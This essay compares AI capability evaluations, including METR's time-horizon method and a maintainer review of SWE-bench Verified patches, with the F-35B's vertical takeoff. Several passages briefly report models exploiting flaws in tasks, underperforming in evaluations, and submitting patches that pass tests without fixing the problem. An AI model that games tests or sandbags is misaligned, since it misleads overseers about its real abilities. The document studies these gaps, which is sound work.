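# Do AI capability evaluations overstate what deployed systems can do? A comparison with the F-35B's vertical takeoff

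## The question, and how AI capability evaluations work

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, rather than how it tends to behave. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and governments, customers and forecasters treat the scores as evidence of what the model will do once deployed. A genuine score can still mislead them, because the test conditions may not hold in use. Similarly, the F-35B fighter has taken off vertically in tests, but it needs a short takeoff run when carrying a useful load of fuel and weapons.

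Demonstrated capability is what a system has done under stated test conditions, and usable capability is what it does under the conditions of its actual use. The two differ because of the operational load, which is everything that real use adds to the test conditions or changes in them. For an aircraft, this load is fuel, weapons and heat, while for an AI system it is messy context, real users, stricter standards, and limits on cost and permissions.

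### One coding task, from set-up to score

Most current evaluations test agents, systems that use tools to work through a job in many steps instead of answering a single question. The tester needs a set of tasks and a model to attempt them. A scaffold, the software around the model, gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The tester sets a budget, in time or in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and decides how many attempts the model gets. A grader marks each attempt, and the marks are combined into a score.

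METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has described its procedure in enough detail to follow one task through it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists a task called munge_data. The agent gets example files showing the same data in two layouts of JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. It has to work out the conversion rules from the examples and write a Python script that applies them. The task is rated as taking a human 56 minutes.

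METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the testers want self-contained, well-specified tasks with success criteria that a program can check. A person or a model can then start without prior context. In a company, the same job might arrive as a complaint that last night's import broke. Half the conversion rules might be known only to a colleague, and one of the example files might be wrong.

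METR's staff try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and fix spurious failures before they move to the larger test set. This is a form of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. A business that buys the same model may tune nothing and may not let the agent run code or access the network, so its system may do worse than the one METR tested. But a business may also build a scaffold around its own data that works better than METR's.

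The agent works on munge_data by reading the examples, then drafting, running and revising a script until it submits an answer or reaches its token or time limit. METR checks afterwards whether the token budget was big enough, because a run that exhausts the budget doesn't show what the model can do. In ordinary use, whoever pays for the tokens may set a lower limit.

METR runs the task six times independently and scores it by the share of runs that succeed. Another tester might credit the task if any run succeeded, which gives a higher score from the same data when the runs end differently. An office worker with a file to convert will often make one request and use whatever comes back.

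The natural automated grader for a script like this one would run it on some files and compare the output with the correct answer. When a grader returns a score on a scale, Kwa and colleagues convert it to pass or fail. For most of their longer tasks, the pass mark is the target score they also set for human testers. A script can pass this kind of check and still be unreadable to the colleague who must maintain it next year, which may matter to an employer even though the grader might not test for it.

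Before accepting the results, METR looks for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the task instead of doing it. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide how to re-score them. Kwa and colleagues also weight the tasks, because many belong to families of similar problems. Each task's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine has three times the influence of a lone task, not nine. The evaluation takes about a thousand runs and at least one to two weeks. Other equally defensible choices of method would have given the same model a different score.

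### The time horizon

A pass rate means little to someone who has never seen the tasks, so Kwa and colleagues convert it into human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, made over 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. For each task, the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, which is twice the first time and half the second. For 21 tasks with no human attempts, the researchers used their own estimates.

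They then fitted a curve for each model, with human time on one axis and the model's chance of success on the other. Written out, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

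Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and the ratio is five. Then β is about 0.86, and the model's predicted chance of success is 66% on the 56-minute munge_data task and at least 80% only on tasks of 24 minutes or less.

In early 2025 the best model that Kwa and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR added an early figure for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities were still rising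 fast and becoming harder to measure. A time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A single horizon is less reliable than its precision suggests. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose published horizon was 59 minutes. It succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, which suggests a longer horizon, but it solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures lowered the whole curve. Long tasks also have the weakest human data. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were rated at eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those.

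The shape of the curve also assumes that each tenfold increase in human time is an equal step in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that this assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where difficulty for AI systems hardly rose on the same 228 tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The fitting procedure matters a little too, since METR (2026) corrected a mistake in March that had made every curve slightly too shallow.

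The time horizon is good evidence that models are improving fast, but rather rough evidence of what a particular model can do. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the reanalysis could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which might affect this result. Kwa and colleagues also put more trust in the slope than in any one model's figure.

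### Best, average and dependable performance

People use a single score to answer three different questions: what the system can do at its best, how well it does on average, and what a user can rely on it to do. If four of the six munge_data runs succeed, the system can do the task and does it two-thirds of the time, but it isn't reliable enough to use without checking the result.

METR reports such figures for GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 can therefore do about two-thirds of these tasks if one success is enough, and about one-third if it must succeed every time. Its average success rate is about half.

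Which figure matters depends on the decision. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack should care about its best performance, since an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success. A manager estimating saved labour wants the average, minus the time spent checking. For work that no one will check, only the dependable figure is useful, and it is the hardest to measure. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could dominate the result. On the curve for the imaginary two-hour model, the 99% point falls at about 35 seconds. That figure is an extrapolation and deserves little trust, but it suggests that the tasks a model can be left to do unchecked may be much shorter than the tasks it can do.

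A system with a 50% success rate is more useful if its failures are predictable. If it always succeeds on one recognisable kind of task and always fails on another, a user can learn which is which and give it only the first kind. A system that fails at random is harder to work with. GPT-5's horizon alone does not show which pattern its failures follow.

### From the test to its use

A score has internal validity if the model earned it through the ability the test is meant to measure. If the test questions were in the model's training data, or if the model could guess a multiple-choice answer by a shortcut, the score overstates the model's ability even on the test's own tasks. External validity is how far the result carries over to other conditions. A test can have internal validity without external validity. For example, even careful grading of munge_data won't show how the agent handles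 conversion rules that a colleague only half remembers.

Kwa and colleagues tried to check external validity themselves. They rated their longer tasks on 16 factors of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but were improving at a similar rate on both kinds. They also gave agents a small set of real issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates matched the contractors' times. A horizon should therefore be read in newcomers' hours. If those ratios held more widely, a two-hour task would take someone who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes.

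The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The report is a review of the science by over 100 experts, with nominees from more than 30 countries. It finds that tests often overstate utility because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Tests can also understate risk, because models sometimes underperform in evaluations and testers cannot foresee every use. Benchmarks can miss some changes altogether. In one experiment covered by the report, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

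That review covers evidence published before December 2025, and models have improved enormously since, but the gap has not closed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's agents perform in its own research. The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI's models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review's coverage. People disagree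 about how to interpret the difference.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) estimates that the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI found on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios are probably less precise than they look, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from Epoch's index instead of using METR measurements of the same models, and a company's workload can include tasks that nobody could have finished. Still, OpenAI's own comparison points in the same direction, and even a much smaller gap would matter to anyone planning around the benchmark figure.

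## The F-35B: what was flown in tests and what is flown in service

The F-35B is one of three versions of the F-35, a single-engine stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. The US Marine Corps, Britain and Italy fly the B version from ships and short airfields. It can hover on thrust alone. A shaft from the engine drives a fan behind the cockpit that blows air straight down, and the exhaust nozzle at the tail swivels to point down. Two smaller nozzles under the wings keep the aircraft level.

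In service, pilots fly the F-35B in a pattern called short takeoff and vertical landing (STOVL). They land vertically as a matter of routine, not only in tests, after burning off fuel. The aircraft cannot take off vertically with a useful load.

### Landing and taking off vertically

A test F-35B made the first vertical landing in March 2010. Doug Pearson, who ran F-35 testing at Lockheed Martin, told Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2010) that the landing showed the aircraft could operate from a very small area at sea or on shore. On 21 March 2013 Major Richard Rusnok landed an F-35B vertically at Yuma, Arizona. *Marine Corps' first operational F-35B conducts initial Vertical Landing* (Reidinger, 2013) describes this as the Corps' first vertical landing outside a testing environment. Rusnok was a test pilot, but the aircraft belonged to an operational squadron.

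The Marines also fly from amphibious assault ships, which have flat decks and carry troops as well as aircraft. Marine Corps Times' *The Marine Corps' No. 1 priority for the F-35* (2019) quotes Vice Admiral Mat Winter, then head of the F-35 programme, as saying that the F-35B lands on these ships only vertically.

The F-35B first took off vertically on 10 May 2013 at Patuxent River in Maryland, seven weeks after the landing at Yuma. In its announcement, carried in Defence IQ's *F-35B Completes First Vertical Takeoff* (2013), Lockheed Martin described vertical takeoff as "not a combat capability". The company said pilots would use it to move an aircraft a short distance, on limited fuel, from a place with no room for a short takeoff.

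FlightGlobal reported at the time that the Marine Corps had required vertical takeoff from the start of the programme, but that an F-35B taking off this way could not carry a tactically significant payload. The Corps planned to use short rolling takeoffs with full fuel and weapons, followed by vertical landings. It already flew its older Harriers, which are famous for vertical takeoff, in much the same way on the overwhelming majority of missions. The F-35B's prototype, the X-35B, had also taken off vertically, in 2001.

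### The arithmetic of a vertical takeoff

An aircraft balanced on its own thrust accelerates upward at

a = g(T/W − 1)

where T is thrust, W is weight and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If weight exceeds thrust, the aircraft stays on the ground. If the two are equal, it can hover but cannot begin to climb.

*F-35A Lightning II*, a Lockheed Martin data sheet that covers all three versions, gives the F-35B 40,500 pounds of vertical thrust, an empty weight of 32,300 pounds and an internal fuel capacity of 13,500 pounds. The thrust figure is "uninstalled", meaning that it excludes any losses from fitting the engine into an airframe. Subtracting the empty weight from the thrust leaves 8,200 pounds for everything else. Full tanks hold 5,300 pounds more fuel than that, so a fully fueled F-35B cannot rise vertically, even without weapons or a pilot.

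The F-35B's standard internal weapons are two 1,000-pound bombs and two air-to-air missiles. *The STOVL Variant of Joint Strike Fighter* (Beisbier, 2002) puts each missile at 325 pounds, so the weapons weigh 2,650 pounds in total. Carrying them leaves 5,550 pounds for fuel, or 41% of a full load, and with that much fuel, thrust only equals weight.

A pilot also needs spare thrust to control the aircraft, and Beisbier allowed 3,000 pounds for this in a vertical landing. If a vertical takeoff needs the same margin, an armed F-35B could take off with only 2,550 pounds of fuel. Beisbier counted 2,200 pounds of fuel for an approach, a vertical landing and a reserve. That would leave 350 pounds for the flight itself, so the aircraft would have to start its landing almost at once.

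These figures are rough, because Beisbier was writing years before the F-35B flew and the sums leave out the pilot and small items such as decoy flares. They also show why the same aircraft can land vertically at the end of a mission.

| Condition of the aircraft | Weight (lb) | Compared with 40,500 lb of thrust |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 32,300 | 8,200 below |
| Full fuel, no weapons | 45,800 | 5,300 above |
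| Full fuel and standard internal weapons | 48,450 | 7,950 above |
| Returning with those weapons and 2,200 lb of fuel | 37,150 | 3,350 below |

The aircraft in the table burns 11,300 pounds of fuel between takeoff and landing. It can then land vertically with all its weapons still on board, and more easily if it has dropped its bombs.

To take off with more weight than the engine can lift vertically, the pilot rolls forward so that the wings carry part of it. RAF's *About the F-35B Lightning* gives a maximum takeoff weight of around 60,000 pounds, nearly 20,000 more than the vertical thrust. Judging the aircraft only by its vertical takeoff would therefore underestimate what it can carry with a few hundred feet of deck.

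### Heat and the reserve of thrust

The 40,500-pound rating isn't inflated. In a ground test, Lockheed Martin (2009) measured 41,100 pounds of thrust on the aircraft itself, against a requirement of 40,550. A company manager described the 550-pound margin, about 1.4%, as excellent. The programme had already raised the requirement once, from 39,000 pounds, after designers had to deal with about 5,000 pounds of extra weight (FlightGlobal).

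The engineers made that measurement on a "hover pit", where they anchored the aircraft to a metal grate 14 feet above a sloping concrete floor so that the exhaust would flow away as it would in free air. This was a sensible way to measure the propulsion system by itself. Close to a real deck, though, exhaust can bounce back into the intakes. The engine then takes in hot, thin air and produces less thrust, as it does on a hot day.

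Marine Corps Times described an F-35B landing vertically on the assault ship Essex in temperatures above 90°F, with a heavier load than most aircraft carry when they return. Because of the heat and weight, the engine did not produce enough thrust when the pilot tried to slow the descent. The pilot landed the aircraft and filed a report. A programme document warned that the problem could lead to a hard landing, an ejection or the loss of the aircraft.

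Pilots had done much of the testing for this kind of landing in lighter aircraft, without heavy weapons. Winter said that the engine was working as designed and that the faults were in the control software and the calibration of a throttle valve. Heat and weight had therefore used up a known margin and also exposed a defect that tests in lighter aircraft had missed. Winter called the incident a one-off and expected a full set of fixes by April 2020. Until then, squadrons could wash salt and dirt off the engine blades more often and limit the weight of returning aircraft.

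Exhaust heat also limits where an F-35B can take off or land vertically. An official of a British air show told AIN (*F-35B Vertically Challenged*, 2014) that a vertical landing or takeoff could damage the inch of porous asphalt covering the concrete runway at RAF Fairford. The aircraft could still make short takeoffs and landings there.

### What the Pentagon asked for

To judge whether an aircraft is useful, a buyer has to specify the load it must carry. The US Department of Defense's *F-35 Lightning II Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2019) sets out the department's formal requirement for the F-35B. The aircraft must take off from a ship's flat deck in 600 feet, carrying two 1,000-pound bombs, two missiles and enough fuel for a combat radius of 450 nautical miles. Combat radius is the distance an aircraft can fly out on a mission and still get home. The F-35B must be able to make this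 takeoff at sea level on a tropical day, with 10 knots of wind over the deck.

The requirement is also that the aircraft can land vertically with both bombs and both missiles unused and enough fuel to fly the approach. An aircraft's bring-back is the fuel and unused weapons it can still carry in a vertical landing. If the bring-back is too small, a pilot who finds no target has to drop expensive weapons into the sea before landing.

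The Department's record of demonstrated performance lists an F-35B takeoff in 471 feet with the required weapons and fuel, against a limit of 600 feet. The entry doesn't give the temperature or the wind. The Department had also set a more ambitious goal of carrying four bombs with a 550-mile radius after a takeoff run of the same 600 feet. The 471-foot takeoff doesn't show that the aircraft can meet that goal.

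In 2012 the Pentagon lengthened the permitted takeoff run from 550 feet to 600, after the estimated distance had grown to 568 feet. The demonstrated 471 feet would have met the old limit too. In *How F-35 Experience Could Reduce Hurdles To Developing Fighters*, the test pilot Dan Levin says that the aircraft now beats its takeoff target by 20% and its bring-back target by more than 7%, though the Pentagon had relaxed both targets. On a load of about 5,000 pounds, 7% is about 350 pounds, which matches the amount left over in the arithmetic above, but the inputs are rough and the match may be luck.

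During development, the F-35B had little weight to spare in meeting its bring-back requirement. At the end of 2012, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) reported in *F-35 JSF* that the aircraft could weigh no more than 32,577 pounds empty to meet its requirements. The current estimate was only 231 pounds below that limit, less than the weight of one missile. Early production aircraft had come out about 150 pounds heavier than predicted, and an error of that size would use up nearly two-thirds of the margin.

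DOT&E also reported that the clutch connecting the engine to the lift fan was heating up more than expected during ordinary forward flight, when the fan isn't in use. If a sensor warned of high temperatures, the pilot had to cool the clutch by flying below 11,000 feet and slower than 280 knots, which in combat would make the aircraft easier to attack. Pilots were also told to avoid landing vertically with a hot clutch if they could. DOT&E judged it impractical to return to a ship in that condition, because the pilot might have no other way to land. Heating earlier in the flight could therefore make a vertical landing inadvisable, which a test of the landing alone might not reveal. Engineers later redesigned the clutch plates.

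### Coming back heavier

Britain wanted the F-35B to be able to land with more unused weapons and fuel than a vertical landing allows. Pocock (2013) reported in *UK Will Try To Boost F-35B Landing Weight* that British officials were satisfied the aircraft could return with its initial internal weapons. But one official thought it prudent to find another 2,000 to 4,000 pounds of landing weight for hot or low-pressure conditions, such as those in the Gulf of Oman. The aircraft would also carry more weapons under its wings when stealth was unnecessary.

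The Royal Navy's answer was the shipborne rolling vertical landing. The pilot approaches the ship from behind and keeps some forward speed until touchdown, so the wings share the weight with the engine. The aircraft then rolls to a stop on the deck. Peter Wilson made the first such landing at sea in October 2018, aboard HMS Queen Elizabeth, after more than 2,000 attempts in a simulator. According to the Royal Navy's *F-35 pilot makes history with revolutionary method of landing jets* (2018), Wilson found that the real landing matched the modelling.

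The Royal Navy (2018) counted 200 short takeoffs, 187 vertical landings and 15 rolling landings in that autumn's trials. The Aviationist's *UK MoD Confirms F-35B Rolling Landings Still in Future Plans* (2025) describes the first rolling landing as a proof of concept. Further trials in 2023 on HMS Prince of Wales, which has equipment to guide pilots through the approach, included rolling landings at night and flights with heavy bombs. A British engineering officer told the U.S. Navy that the data would inform decisions on whether to clear the aircraft for heavier takeoffs and landings.

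Those decisions were still open two years later. In December 2025, Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *F-35 Aircraft* (Pollard, 2025), that a commercial partner was still analysing the 2023 results. He was responding to reports that the government had cancelled the technique. UK Defence Journal's *UK explains delay to F-35B SRVL upgrade* found that the government had only delayed fitting the equipment to HMS Queen Elizabeth. So the F-35B landing that pilots had flown in trials but not yet in regular service is the rolling landing. Its trial pointed to a greater capability than crews could yet use, because the navy still had to establish that they could land this way safely and at an acceptable cost.

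### Developmental and operational testing

Military aircraft go through developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the aircraft performs as its designers intended, controlling the conditions and often changing one thing at a time. DOT&E counts this work in "test points", which are discrete measurements of performance under specified conditions. Operational testing assesses whether ordinary crews can carry out realistic missions with the aircraft, using the equipment and support they would have in service.

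The number of flights is a poor measure of progress in either kind of testing. By November 2012, test teams had made 374 F-35B flights that year to study how the aircraft handled, compared with 244 planned. But they had completed only 1,075 of the 1,939 test points planned for the period, mainly because unexpectedly high loads on the weapon-bay doors delayed the work. The teams used the time to take measurements planned for later years.

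In May 2015 the Marine Corps took six F-35Bs at a time aboard the assault ship USS Wasp for 12 days and called the event "Operational Test One". *Observations on the Marine Corps F-35B Demonstration on USS Wasp* (2015), by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), says the event wasn't an operational test in either a formal or an informal sense, and lists what a real one would have needed.

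- The ship would have carried the rest of its air group, more than 20 other aircraft competing for deck space and equipment. Only three rescue helicopters joined the F-35Bs.
- The aircraft would have carried and used real weapons. On the Wasp they had no clearance to carry any.
- Their combat electronics would have had to work. Some aircraft lacked key systems, and crews often ignored faults that did not affect safety or the limited training.
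- Uniformed mechanics would have done the maintenance with the help and spare parts available at war. Contractors gave them a great deal of help, and parts arrived quickly from shore.

Even with these advantages, the Marines struggled to keep more than two or three of the six aircraft ready to fly on any given day. The director could reasonably expect a real deployment to be harder, so these poor results were informative, while good results would have had to be interpreted much more cautiously.

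The counting method also made the event look busier. During one flight of 1 hour and 36 minutes, a pilot made six short takeoffs and six vertical landings, refuelling twice with the engine running. Marine Corps and press reports would have counted this as six sorties, while DOT&E counted one flight. Both counts are accurate, but a reader who takes a sortie to mean a complete combat mission will think the pilot flew six missions. The Marine Corps declared its F-35Bs ready for initial operations that July.

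Testers can also run tests that fall between a controlled measurement and a full mission. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* describes three kinds of test for later versions of the F-35's software. In "capability test events", crews check new functions or fixes in small, tightly controlled scenarios, often with unfinished software. "Mission area trials" usually take place inside large military exercises, where the F-35 works with other aircraft. Dedicated operational tests assess whole missions against varying numbers of enemy aircraft and ground threats, normally with the software that ordinary squadrons will receive.

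The F-35's formal operational tests began in November 2018. They should have ended in February 2019, under a schedule that the Department of Defense approved in March 2012. The tests depended partly on the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator in which pilots fly a model of the F-35 against modelled threats. Engineers were late in building it and showing that it represented the aircraft and its opponents well enough for testers to rely on. In its 2019 report, the department moved the expected end of the tests to September 2020 because of the simulator and to allow time for trials over a sea range in California. The tests ended in September 2023, after pilots had completed the simulator trials.

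When the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had been building production aircraft for nearly 13 years. The Marines had been operating theirs for more than eight years before the formal tests ended, so service use had produced a lot of evidence, including the landing on the Essex. But learning this way was expensive, because any fault found late might already be in hundreds of aircraft.

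The aircraft also keeps changing. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* reports that US forces had received 158 F-35s with upgraded computers by the end of September 2025. Nobody had completed any dedicated operational testing of that configuration, and none of those aircraft was ready for combat. The tests that ended in 2023 can't fully show how well the upgraded aircraft work.

### The comparison as four premises

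Applied to AI, the comparison with the F-35B's vertical takeoff rests on four premises:

1. The demonstration was real. The system did what the testers reported, under the conditions they reported.
2. Its performance depends on its load.
3. Service requires more load than the test included.
4. More load always lowers performance.

If all four are true, the system will do less in service than it did in the test. All four are true of the F-35B's vertical takeoff. The aircraft did leave the ground on its own thrust, but whether it can do so depends on its weight. A combat mission needs far more fuel and weapons than a short hop, and every added pound reduces the spare thrust.

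If more load always lowers performance, then performance depends on load, but the two claims are worth separating because a system can be very sensitive to its conditions and still do better in some of them. Within an AI system's operational load, a confusing request may lower performance, while access to a company's own records may raise it. More weight always lowers the aircraft's performance, but other differences between a test and service can help. Wind over a ship's deck, for example, helps an F-35B take off because air is already moving over its wings.

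The other premises can also fail for AI. A test doesn't demonstrate a capability if the model got its score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Some tests are also harder than the work a customer has in mind, so deployment adds no difficulty.

A planner can also add up the weight of fuel, bombs and missiles in pounds and compare the total with the thrust before anyone flies. Nobody can add up an unclear request, a missing colleague and a strict reviewer in the same way. Kwa and colleagues' 16 messiness factors help describe such conditions, but they don't provide a number to subtract from a time horizon. Even if all four premises held for an AI system, they would show only that its performance falls in use, and someone would still have to measure by how much.

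Lockheed Martin had said that the vertical takeoff involved limited fuel and was no use in combat, so it misled only people who ignored those conditions. The landing on the Essex is a more worrying precedent for AI, because users can allow for a limit that testers have stated, but not for a weakness that nobody has found because the tests were not demanding enough. Vertical landing was a routine manoeuvre that the Marines had good reason to trust, and the fault appeared only when a heavy aircraft landed on a hot day.

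## Code that passes the benchmark but would not be merged

Coding benchmarks have a weakness like the one the landing on the Essex exposed. They run a model's code through tests, but the people who would have to maintain the code don't review it. In March 2026, METR published a study of what happens when maintainers review such code.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

Open-source projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes. A user reports a problem as an "issue", and anyone with a fix can submit it as a pull request. The project's maintainers review the request, often ask for changes, and merge it into the code once they are satisfied.

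SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems built from repairs of this kind in 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). An automated grader then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other group passes on the old code and should keep passing unless the patch has broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

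For about two years, companies quoted SWE-bench Verified scores when they released new models. A score of 60% means that the model's code passed the tests for 60% of the benchmark's issues, which may overstate the share of issues it could resolve in a similar software project.

### What the maintainers reviewed

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by GPT-5 and four Anthropic models. The oldest model was from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was from late 2025.

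For each patch, the maintainer decided whether to merge it or request changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the patch was to mergeable. The researchers mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, although the maintainers may sometimes have guessed from the style.

Some of the arrangements favoured the models. The researchers removed leftover debugging files, and they asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any. In the main analysis, maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the automated grader, and METR counted the rest as rejected. To check that assumption, METR also had maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues. They found a valid fix among the failed patches for one issue.

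### Allowing for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches (about 32 of 47), even though a maintainer of the same project had approved each one before. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small details that reviewers disagree about. It would be unfair to expect maintainers to accept every model patch when they didn't accept every human one.

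METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model attempts 100 issues, 74 of its patches pass the grader, and the maintainers accept 34. Dividing 34% by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%. The grader's pass rate stays at 74% because all the human patches pass the grader. The adjustment shrinks the gap between the two rates from 40 percentage points to 24.

Across the five real models, the adjusted gap averaged 24.2 points (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 without the adjustment. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the grader and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. So even allowing for strict reviewers, around four in ten passing patches would fail review. METR rounds this to "roughly half".

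The baseline is the weak point in this calculation, because it comes from only 47 human patches and the published standard error leaves out its uncertainty. Maintainers accepted 32 of the 47, which gives a simple 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that interval and 30 at the high end. There would be no gap if the maintainers had accepted only about 40% of the human patches. The evidence that a gap exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size.

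It also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest may have higher standards or may just have had a stricter reviewer.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes according to the grader and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. This gap looks much larger than 24 points because success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in success shortens the 50% horizon a lot. With the slope of the imaginary two-hour model described earlier, cutting the horizon from 50 minutes to 8 lowers success on a 50-minute task from 50% to 17%. Both horizons are rough, because the benchmark's tasks span a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate.

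### Why they said no

The least serious complaint was poor code quality, meaning that the patch worked but was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The benchmark does not measure how hard such code will be for a colleague to maintain, and adding more tests of the same kind would not change that.

Other patches fixed the issue but broke something elsewhere. The benchmark checks for some of this breakage with tests that should pass both before and after the repair. But those tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check, while a maintainer knows which other parts of the project depend on the code. More thorough testing could detect some of the remaining breakage without a human reviewer.

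The most serious complaint was that the patch didn't properly solve the problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that this accounted for a meaningful share of the rejections. The comparison with the F-35B fails here because its first premise is that the demonstration was real, and these patches passed tests that were too weak to detect that the repair didn't work.

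The mix of complaints changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches as failing at their core function. On many problems where the previous model had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 failed only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. Its horizon was slightly longer than Opus 4's according to the grader (39 minutes against 35) but shorter according to the maintainers (2 minutes against 4). The horizons are too noisy to give that reversal much weight, but it shows how a buyer who compared only test scores could choose the wrong model.

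### Errors in the other direction

The benchmark's tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark). In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue, so a programmer who wrote a correct fix but chose another name would fail.

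This rate of wrongful rejection is much higher than the one in 27 that METR found, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model had failed to solve, while METR used a small, non-random sample from a pilot and a later check.

The benchmark was also contaminated, meaning that models had seen the answers in training. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original human repairs, sometimes from little more than a problem's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Unfair tests can make a score too low, and weak tests or remembered answers can make it too high, so subtracting 24 points from a new model's score would not correct for all of these errors.

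### Whether the gap is growing

Maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate. If that continued, benchmark scores would become steadily more misleading. But METR treats this as weak evidence, for good reasons. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the trend rests on five models. Without GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it was released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, which had two of the four reviewers, the trend went in the opposite direction.

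Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, thinks gaps of two to ten times close quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder. Going from an 8-minute horizon to a 50-minute one takes about 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months at that pace. That estimate holds only if acceptance by maintainers improves as fast as those capabilities, and the study has too little data to show whether it does.

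### Capability or instructions

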